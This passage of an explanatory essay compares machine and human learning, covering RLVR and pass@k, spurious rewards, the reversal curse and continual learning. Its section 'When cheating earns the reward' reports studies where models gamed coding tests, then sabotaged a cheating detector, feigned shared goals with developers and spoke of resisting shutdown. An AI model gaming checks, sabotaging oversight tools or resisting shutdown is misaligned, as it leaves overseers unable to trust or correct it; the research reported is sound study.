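In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment,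 single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during RL, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone picking numbers at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Results were similar for programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

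Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised success at every number of attempts. They concluded that RLVR, as researchers then practised it, sharpened existing abilities without adding new ones.

### Longer and broader training

One reply was that Yue and colleagues had not trained for long enough. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran RL on a small model for more than 2,000 steps, using logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. They reported that the trained model could solve some kinds of problem that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. *BroRL* (2025) recommends many more attempts per problem during training, and in its simulations this stopped correct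 answers from losing probability. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 to 32 attempts, which helped only slightly.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent, so more practice on that problem can hardly raise it. Practice can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which may leave it unable to solve other problems. In their experiment, the last three-quarters of training raised average single-attempt success on two tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

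Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Luck may explain part of this, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 500 will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. In a better test, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but Chen and colleagues gave every failure a reward of −1, so the model learned only by making its wrong answers less likely. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30.

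Adding a little teaching can achieve more than RL alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RL. After three such rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The new solution methods probably came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model.

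Marks for individual steps can also speed up learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one AIME problem that it solved 3.9 per cent of the time. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2 per cent, and partial credit for five parts of the solution raised it to 92.2 per cent. A success rate of 3.9 per cent already means a pass@128 of 99 per cent, so by Yue and colleagues' standard the model could solve the problem from the start, although Clay and colleagues present the result as RL teaching a new behaviour. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, so that its success rate fell to zero, neither reward brought the answer back, but partial credit got the model to relearn some of the steps.

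People have no straightforward equivalent of pass@256, because a language model starts each attempt afresh, while a person remembers the last attempt and tries something else. These studies did not test people. Practice does make people more reliable at things they sometimes get right, such as a tennis serve, so sharpening is not unique to machines. But it would be odd for a person to lose the ability to solve one problem by practising another.

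### Joining known steps together

Experiments with invented tasks give a clearer answer, because the researchers control what the model has already learned. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of simple operations separately and found that RL could then teach it to combine them. Qu (2026) investigated when this works in *Primitives and Paths*, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134.

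Qu trained three small models until they performed each of two operations almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 test problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. RL did not help two of the models. The third went from zero to solving 48 per cent on a single attempt, because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began. With a hundred worked examples of mixed problems, the other two could also solve some before RL. One of them solved 6 per cent of the mixed problems before RL and 45 per cent after it, and its pass@64 rose from 18 to 48 per cent.

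So RL can do more than sharpen, but it needs occasional successes to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that RL extended a model's skill at two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but achieved nothing if the model had never seen parts combined. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains in pass@128 only on tasks that were difficult for the model but within reach.

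RL seems to help less when a task needs a new idea. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL, it solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined features it had seen only separately, such as a box that both moved and rotated, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all problems with a new kind of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics problems that call for an unfamiliar strategy.

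Studies of the networks' internal activity have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning-related patterns of activity that were absent early in RL and present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be right, since the studies measured different things.

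A person who can do both of Qu's operations could presumably do one after the other when asked, without any reward. People do sometimes fail to combine things they know, but they can also ask what went wrong or try a simpler case. The only feedback Qu's models received was whether their final answer was correct.

### The open problems of 2026

These experiments used small models and problems with known answers. In 2026, much larger models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. One of the latest was the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into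 itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, which rules out the crudest version of the sharpening view, in which RL only helps a model recall what people have already worked out. It doesn't rule out the version Yue and colleagues defended, because a base model might, with very small probability, produce such a proof by combining familiar steps.

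*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in seven. RL that only made familiar steps more reliable would therefore make a practically unreachable proof easy to find. The proof would be an "existing ability" of the base model only in a weak sense, since Yue and colleagues themselves note that tokens picked at random would eventually spell out any proof.

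The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample, which the model Fable had helped to find, was very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a blind search. Something in Fable's training had evidently made it more likely to propose promising candidates.

It isn't publicly known whether that was RL. OpenAI has said since 2024 that it trains its reasoning models with large-scale RL, and DeepSeek has published its method for R1. But internal models found the counterexample for invariant subspaces and the core of the algorithm that Anthropic describes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Outsiders can't sample from those models or their base models, so they can't compare pass@k before and after RL. They also can't separate the effect of RL from that of more pretraining, expert solutions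 in the training data or more time to think about each problem. The results show that models with all of these can do original mathematics, but they don't show which part of the training made it possible.

### Rewards that carried no information

If RL mostly brings out what a model can already do, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. Before the RL training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

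| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often before RL | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer, if placed in the required box | 13.8 |

A language model should learn nothing from a random reward. In the REINFORCE update, the reward multiplies s − p, where s is 1 if a token is sampled and 0 otherwise, and p is the token's probability. The average of s − p is zero because the model samples each token as often as its probability implies. If the reward is unrelated to the token, the average update is also zero.

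In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping, a detail of GRPO. GRPO updates the model several times from one batch of answers, and clipping stops these updates from raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does.

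Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing computer code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training, it did so in over 90 per cent, even when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. At those rates, going from 65 to 90 per cent would add only about 8 points to the score, so the increased use of code can explain less than half of the 21.4-point gain.

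The results depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut an OLMo 3 model's score on school mathematics from 86 to about 32 per cent, while its scores in other subjects barely changed. When random rewards were given on a wide mixture of tasks, all its abilities collapsed.

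Critics suspected that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of a problem's text, could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards gave consistent gains on newly generated problems. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this suspicion. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that what matters is whether a model is already good at the kind of task, regardless of whether it has seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts and models.

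A simpler criticism is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that a model said to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* notes that the starting score was 64.3 per cent in other measurements, and Chen and colleagues got 64.5 for the same model when they accepted a correct answer in any box. Measured from 64.3, the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4.

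People can also improve without useful feedback, as the children in Ramscar and Yarlett's study did with irregular plurals. But a student given random marks might notice that they made no sense and ignore them. Shao and colleagues' experiment did not test people, but someone who took random marks seriously would have no obvious reason to settle on the method they already used most, as Qwen did.

### A million attempts at one problem

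In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the reward but trained a smaller Qwen mathematics model on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its score on the 500 test problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same score.

The question was not hard. Before training, the model usually got everything right except the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. Over half of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, but the answer key listed 12.8. The training rewarded a slightly wrong answer, and the model still improved at other problems.

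Within 100 training steps, the model was solving the sail problem almost every time, yet its average score on six tests rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. By then it had attempted the sail problem over a million times. Its reasoning on that problem had become unintelligible text in several languages that still contained the correct calculation, while its solutions to other problems remained readable.

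Most of the improvement came from getting the model to give its answers in the form the checker expected. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues state that 8.6 of the 37.6 points went beyond this format correction. They also raised the score by 27.4 points with no reward, by training the model to vary its output. The method worked on a Llama model in their tests, but when Shao and colleagues tried it on a wider range of models, those outside the Qwen family often gained nothing.

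A person can learn the format of an exam from one marked script, so that part of the result has a human parallel, although the person needs one reading rather than a million attempts. It is harder to find a parallel for the remaining 8.6 points. Wang and colleagues saw gains in every branch of mathematics on the test. A student who did the sail problem every day for a year might become very quick at cube roots, but few teachers would expect the student's geometry to improve.

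### When cheating earns the reward

A reward can also strengthen behaviour that nobody wanted, such as exploiting badly written tests, which Turner discussed. One trick in coding tasks is to end the program early with the signal that means success. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when such tricks are rewarded. They trained a model on documents describing the tricks, then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

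Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse things that had never earned a reward, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 per cent of trials. RLHF afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. The researchers had told the model about the tricks and picked tasks with weak tests, so the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

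Learning to game tasks can affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects even without RL. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand examples of gaming harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a careless grader. The model then gave some alarming answers on unrelated subjects, including how it would resist being shut down.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simple remedy. They changed only the instructions during RL, adding a line to the prompt to tell the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, with the same tricks and rewards as before, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

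The pretraining update suggests how a sentence in the prompt could have this effect. In another 2025 study, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the models learned to use capitals but still answered in English once that prompt was removed. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95. The push towards that word, 1 − p, then drops from 0.99 to 0.05, so training has little left to change. Similarly, a model given permission to cheat can do so without becoming generally less obedient.

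A less flattering explanation is that the model may have learned to misbehave only when the training prompt is present. In that case, any unusual prompt would have worked, and the misconduct could return in the right setting. Riché and nielsrolf raised this problem in a February 2026 essay, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common remedies can hide misconduct so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A convincing test would have to look for misconduct under prompts that resemble those used in training, as well as under ordinary ones.

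People also distinguish between permitted and forbidden deception. A poker player who bluffs all evening doesn't usually start lying outside the game, while an employee who gets away with false expenses may go on to something worse. A 2016 experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues offers some evidence of such escalation. People advised a partner on how much money was in a jar, and those who profited from misleading the partner did so by larger amounts as the task went on. But their dishonesty grew within one task, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' model went from cheating on tests to sabotage. None of the three model experiments tested people on the same task with and without permission, so the human side of the comparison rests mostly on everyday observation.

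### Reasons and examples

If the same act can teach different lessons, developers may do better to teach the reasons for the act as well. Anthropic has reported that training Claude on demonstrations of good behaviour is often not enough, and that teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others can work better. In one comparison, researchers gave the model test scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, then trained it on the answers in which it had resisted. This cut the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, although the training closely resembled the test. When they rewrote the answers to include the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

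Some of the benefit may come from better examples, because the rewritten answers contained extra text written to be admirable. Still, the size of the difference suggests that the bare demonstrations let the model learn something narrower than its trainers intended, such as how to recognise that type of scenario.

Model spec midtraining, a related method that Anthropic described in 2026, comes between pretraining and training on demonstrations. It trains the model on a varied collection of artificial documents about the principles it should follow and the purpose of each. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models trained this way kept to their values significantly better, even in situations that the training had not covered. Teaching the principles first makes sense if a demonstration is ambiguous. An assistant that declines to give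 out a customer's address might be protecting privacy or avoiding work, and a model already trained on the principle is more likely to pick the right interpretation.

Trained models look most like taught people in this result. In van der Kleij and colleagues' meta-analysis, explanations helped students more than correct answers alone. Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported in 1967 that middle-class American children whose parents explained how misbehaviour affected others showed more signs of conscience than those whose parents relied on force. That was a correlation, and parents may find it easier to reason with children who already behave well. Anthropic's researchers could assign the training, so on this narrow point the evidence that reasons make a difference is better for models than for children. But a child can find a reason unconvincing and argue with it, while the training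 update makes an explanation's text more probable whether or not the explanation is good.

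## Learning in the weights and learning from the prompt

Developers can give a model an explanation by training on it, which changes the model's parameters, or by putting it in the prompt, which changes the model's answers in that conversation but not its parameters. Researchers disagree about which human process each of these resembles. Popular accounts compare training with childhood or school, while Karpathy compares it with evolution. If he is right, learning from the prompt would be closer to the learning people do during their lives.

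### Training as a substitute for evolution

In his conversation with Patel, Karpathy gave the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they give a model its starting abilities by having it imitate text from the internet, a process Karpathy calls "crappy evolution".

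Patel objected that evolution mainly passes on a way of learning, because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. He put its size at three gigabytes, but it could fit into 750 megabytes, since it has about three billion letters and each of the four kinds can be coded in two bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. By comparison, a 70-billion-parameter language model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a developer can copy all of its parameters to another computer.

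The size limit is compatible with the zebra example, because a short set of growth rules can build a large and useful structure, just as a short computer program can draw an elaborate pattern. But the limit does rule out inheriting anything like the contents of an encyclopedia, which a language model learns in pretraining.

Karpathy accepted that the comparison is imperfect. He thinks pretraining fills the network with facts and, separately, builds the machinery for solving problems and learning from a prompt. Only the machinery resembles what Patel thinks evolution provides. Karpathy suspects that the facts hinder models because they rely on them too much, and he would like to remove some of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

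The facts a language model learns in pretraining correspond to what people learn from their culture. A Tukanoan cook learns from older women how to prepare cassava, and she doesn't inherit the recipe in her genes. A language model gets both the recipe and the ability to follow recipes from the same training. Pretraining therefore supplies things that people get separately from evolution, culture and individual learning.

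Evolution also works differently from pretraining. Genes vary at random, and an animal that survives to breed passes on helpful and harmful ones together. Its survival is evaluative feedback with a severe credit assignment problem, because it doesn't show which genes helped. "Guessing and being corrected" describes evolution better than it describes pretraining, in which backpropagation calculates a helpful change for every parameter.

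### How a model learns from a prompt

If a prompt reads "strawberry: red, banana: yellow, plum:", a language model will usually continue with "purple", although the prompt contains no instruction to name colours. This is called in-context learning, and it depends on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Parts of a transformer called attention heads compare each token with the earlier ones and bring forward information from the relevant ones.

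*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) studied this process in small transformers and 530 people. The people saw a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, with a picture in the middle, and had to choose the number that went with the middle picture. During training, that picture also appeared in the ring, and the right number was always three steps clockwise from it. Participants could discover this rule from feedback, or they could ignore the ring and memorise the number for each picture.

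Whether they learned to use the rule or their memory depended on how often pictures were repeated. The researchers then tested the rule with new pictures and memory with familiar pictures that were missing from the ring. Guessing would score about 10 per cent.

| Learner and training | Test of the rule | Test of memory |
|---|---|---|
| People, all pictures equally common | 86% | 7% |
| People, a few pictures repeated very often | 17% | 97% |
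| Transformers, all pictures equally common | about 100% | chance |
| Transformers, a few pictures repeated very often | near chance | about 100% |

With a mixture of both kinds of training, 34 per cent of people and about 62 per cent of transformers learned to do both.

In the transformers that used the rule, one attention head attached information about each picture to the number three steps further on. A second head found the number with information about the middle picture and copied it. To see how people did the task, the researchers blurred the screen and let participants uncover small areas with a mouse. People who had learned the rule found the matching picture and then moved three steps round. They used the same two operations, but only for the picture they needed, while a transformer links all the pictures to their numbers at once.

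The transformers had acquired this skill through gradient descent. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and it is the main argument for comparing training with evolution. Karpathy said that in-context learning may itself involve something like gradient descent. He recalled research in which networks learned to fit a line to points in their prompt, and their internal calculations resembled the steps of gradient descent. But he said nobody really knows whether language models work this way.

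### Facts that run in one direction

If both kinds of learning worked the same way, a model should be able to use a fact equally well whether it came from training or from the prompt. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the clearest evidence that it can't in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", wrote each in 30 different ways, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means they trained the existing model further on a small set of texts. When the description came first in training, the model could give the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. For facts with the name first, the figures were 50 per cent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. When tested in reverse, the model did not even give the right name a higher probability than a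 random name from the same set.

The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. When a statement was in the prompt, however, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

The pretraining update explains the failure. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" raises the probability of the title after the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title in that sentence, so the gradient doesn't directly raise the probability of the name after the title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls this training signal "intrinsically directional".

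People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as this one. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) reports a brain-scanning study in which people and macaques learned to associate pictures with sounds in a fixed order. Human brains showed a surprise response to a wrong pairing in either order, while the monkeys' brains did so only in the order they had learned. The first experiment had 31 people but only two monkeys, though an earlier study of 20 baboons found a similar pattern. The baboons had learned pairs to over 80 per cent accuracy, but scored 54 per cent when the order was reversed, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On this point, fine-tuning resembles animal conditioning more than human learning.

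Changes to training can reduce this failure, so it is not a permanent limit of language models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success at reversals from near zero to 50 per cent by changing only the training data (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*). Another remedy is to hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. With this method, a model in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) got 86 per cent of reversals about invented celebrities right. It got none right when the training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for.

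They then compared the network's activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two differed widely. In one of their models, a simple statistical test could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model had apparently stored the fact and its reverse as separate facts. The test could detect only linear relations, so it may have missed a more complicated link.

### The same facts taught both ways

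Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods more systematically. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, and then asked it the same questions. The model scored nearly perfectly on reversals of facts about invented celebrities when the facts were in its prompt, and near zero after fine-tuning. It was also much better at drawing conclusions from pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" when they were in the prompt.

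The gap was smaller when the facts were related. The researchers built an imaginary world of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. Fine-tuning on facts about this world did better than chance on reversals, probably because other facts helped the model infer the answer. For example, having learned that eagles have wings gives a model some help in reversing "birds include eagles." When training contained only one fact about a category, the prompt had hardly any advantage over fine-tuning. The complete failure on invented celebrities may therefore exaggerate the problem for well-known subjects, where a model has read many connected statements in different orders.

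The researchers also found a way to make fine-tuning score as well as learning from the prompt, and sometimes better. They had a model read the facts in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then added these conclusions to the training text. A student who rewrites lecture notes and works out their implications does much the same. The experiments used only one main model, and the nonsense words may have made its task harder.

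Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect these results with rat experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s, including work by Tolman. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place, so they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training usually fails to produce this kind of learning, because it stores information in a form that suits the current training task.

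They tried to fix this by putting the original experience back into the prompt when it became relevant, much as human memory for particular events may do. A model with this help did better on many tests where ordinary training had failed. But their retrieval system always supplied the relevant experience, whereas a person or a practical AI system would have to find it.

### Working memory and slow learning

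Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) argue in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* that a model's in-context learning resembles the way people work out a rule in working memory, and that changes to its weights resemble people's slow learning through practice.

Part of the evidence comes from how the order of examples affects learning. When a simple rule separates two categories, such as short lines and long lines, people learn better if they see all the examples of one category before the other. When the categories depend on length and angle together, people learn better if the examples are mixed. A network that could learn only by changing its weights always did better with mixed examples, because when the examples were grouped it forgot the first category while learning the second. A network trained on many small tasks until it could learn new ones from its prompt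 showed the same pattern as people when it could learn both from the prompt and by changing its weights.

The researchers chose those small tasks to produce an advantage for grouped examples, so this success is not very surprising. The results from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more informative, because these models had no such special training and still showed the same advantage on a related task. In that task, an animal's colour determined one coordinate of its position on a grid and its species determined the other. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations, both models could place most of the others. When the researchers rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied, both did badly.

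The two kinds of learning also compete. If the prompt already leads the network to the right answer, training has little left to change, as when Tan and colleagues told models in the prompt that they always speak Spanish. Russin and colleagues made the prompt less useful by randomly hiding examples in it. The network then learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but it remembered more when later tested with no examples in the prompt. Similarly, people learn more slowly but retain more when they have more to hold in working memory. The parallel is weaker if Collins is right that slow learning in people is a habit that hardly depends on errors.

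### What the storage figures measure

Patel suggested to Karpathy that models seem more intelligent in context because they store far more about each token there. His example was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, that is

70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.07 bits per training token

When the same model reads a prompt, it keeps a record of each token for its attention heads to use. Each of its 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers, at two bytes per number:

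80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 320 kilobytes per prompt token

This is about 35 million times as much, but that doesn't mean the model learns 35 million times as much from a prompt. A prompt that repeated "the" a thousand times would take up 320 megabytes and teach the model nothing. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. The computer calculates the rest of each token's 320 kilobytes from the text and the existing parameters, and could delete it all and calculate it again.

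The figure of 0.07 bits is more informative, because it shows that the parameters can't contain the training text word for word. Karpathy calls their contents a "hazy recollection", like someone's memory of a book they read a year ago, and compares the prompt to working memory. He points out that a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in the prompt. But a prompt can hold the whole book, which is far more than human working memory can hold. Collins's participants had trouble with six pictures.

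### Whether learning stops after training

Riemer and Peter (2025) write in *AI doesn't really 'learn'* that systems such as ChatGPT stop learning once their developers have built them. A chatbot can remember a user's name because the software stores the name in a separate database and inserts it into the prompt. When a user corrects a chatbot's mistake, the correction doesn't carry over to other users.

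"Guessing and being corrected" is a fair description of what happens to the parameters, but it is too narrow an account of learning. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and used them on later levels while its parameters stayed fixed. Psychologists would call that learning if a person did it. What the model learned lasts as long as the software keeps the model's notes and returns them to the prompt.

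Henry Molaison had severe amnesia after an operation in 1953 removed most of his hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for new memories of events. He could follow a conversation but soon forgot that it had taken place. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. A deployed model with a notebook is in the opposite position, because it can have a full record of its practice even though the practice has changed nothing in the network.

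Some models' parameters do change after release. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's former student Javed describes how the coding company Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from its users. He accepts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, because the company pools data from thousands of people before each update. Someone who wants to teach the model one particular thing has to compete with what everybody else is teaching it.

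### Forgetting

Cursor pools its data because training on one new example at a time can destroy what a model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If engineers trained the toy model only on sentences in which cups fall off shelves, "shelf" would probably become more likely after "the leaf fell off the" too, because the model uses many of the same parameters for both openings. No sentence about trees would lower its probability again. Pretraining largely avoids this problem by mixing subjects, so that sentences about trees keep turning up.

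Learning a new task can interfere with an old one in people too, though it's common to claim otherwise. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) had people and networks learn one task, then another, and then return to the first. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks benefited more from what they already knew, but then had more trouble with the original task. The people whom the researchers call "lumpers" gained more from the similarity and suffered more interference than the "splitters". *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* likewise reports interference in brains and networks when two tasks were similar but not identical.

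Networks can still forget much more completely than people. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained transformers first on varied pictures and then on repeated ones. The transformers learned the rule, then lost it as they memorised the repeated pictures. Transformers trained in the opposite order lost their memory of the repeated pictures. People who started with varied pictures kept more of the rule than those who started with repeated ones, and remembered the repeated pictures just as well. The networks were tiny and had no other training, so a large language model might forget less.

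One long-standing explanation of the human advantage is that the brain has two systems. The hippocampus quickly records new events and replays them to the cortex, which changes slowly and so keeps what it already holds. Processes within single neurons may also protect memories. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) reports on a modelling study which suggests that inhibiting particular dendrites lets overlapping groups of neurons form without erasing existing memories. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method, borrowed from biology at least in name, for helping language models retain knowledge while they continue to learn.

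### The case for learning all the time

Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because, in his view, all learning is continual and a separate training phase is the anomaly. He and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, base their case on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complicated than any mind, partly because it contains so many other minds. A learner's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the learner should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

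His interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, suggested instead that the weights could hold skills everyone needs and the prompt could hold whatever is particular to one user. Javed agreed that context can help but insisted that the weights must change too. Russin and colleagues' results give him some support, since Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 learned poorly from the prompt when there was no simple rule to find. Those are old models, though, and newer ones have learned whole games from their prompts. A prompt seems less suited to learning something like walking by sight, which takes years of practice and which nobody can fully put into words.

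Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but his cure is still a research plan. It would begin by giving every weight its own step size, which the network would also learn. Most weights would then hardly move in response to a new example, and the few that needed to change could change quickly. He would also keep adding new units with random connections, as in continual backprop, a method he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. That paper mainly addressed a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Javed says that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train one from scratch. Sutton hopes to combine the methods successfully in the next couple of years.

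Developers also have a reason to stop the learning. According to Sutton, people check and correct a language model's knowledge during its later training, and freezing the weights keeps it correct. A model that continued learning would have to keep its knowledge consistent by itself, which Sutton calls Oak Lab's biggest ambition.

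## Whether the way a system learned shows that it understands

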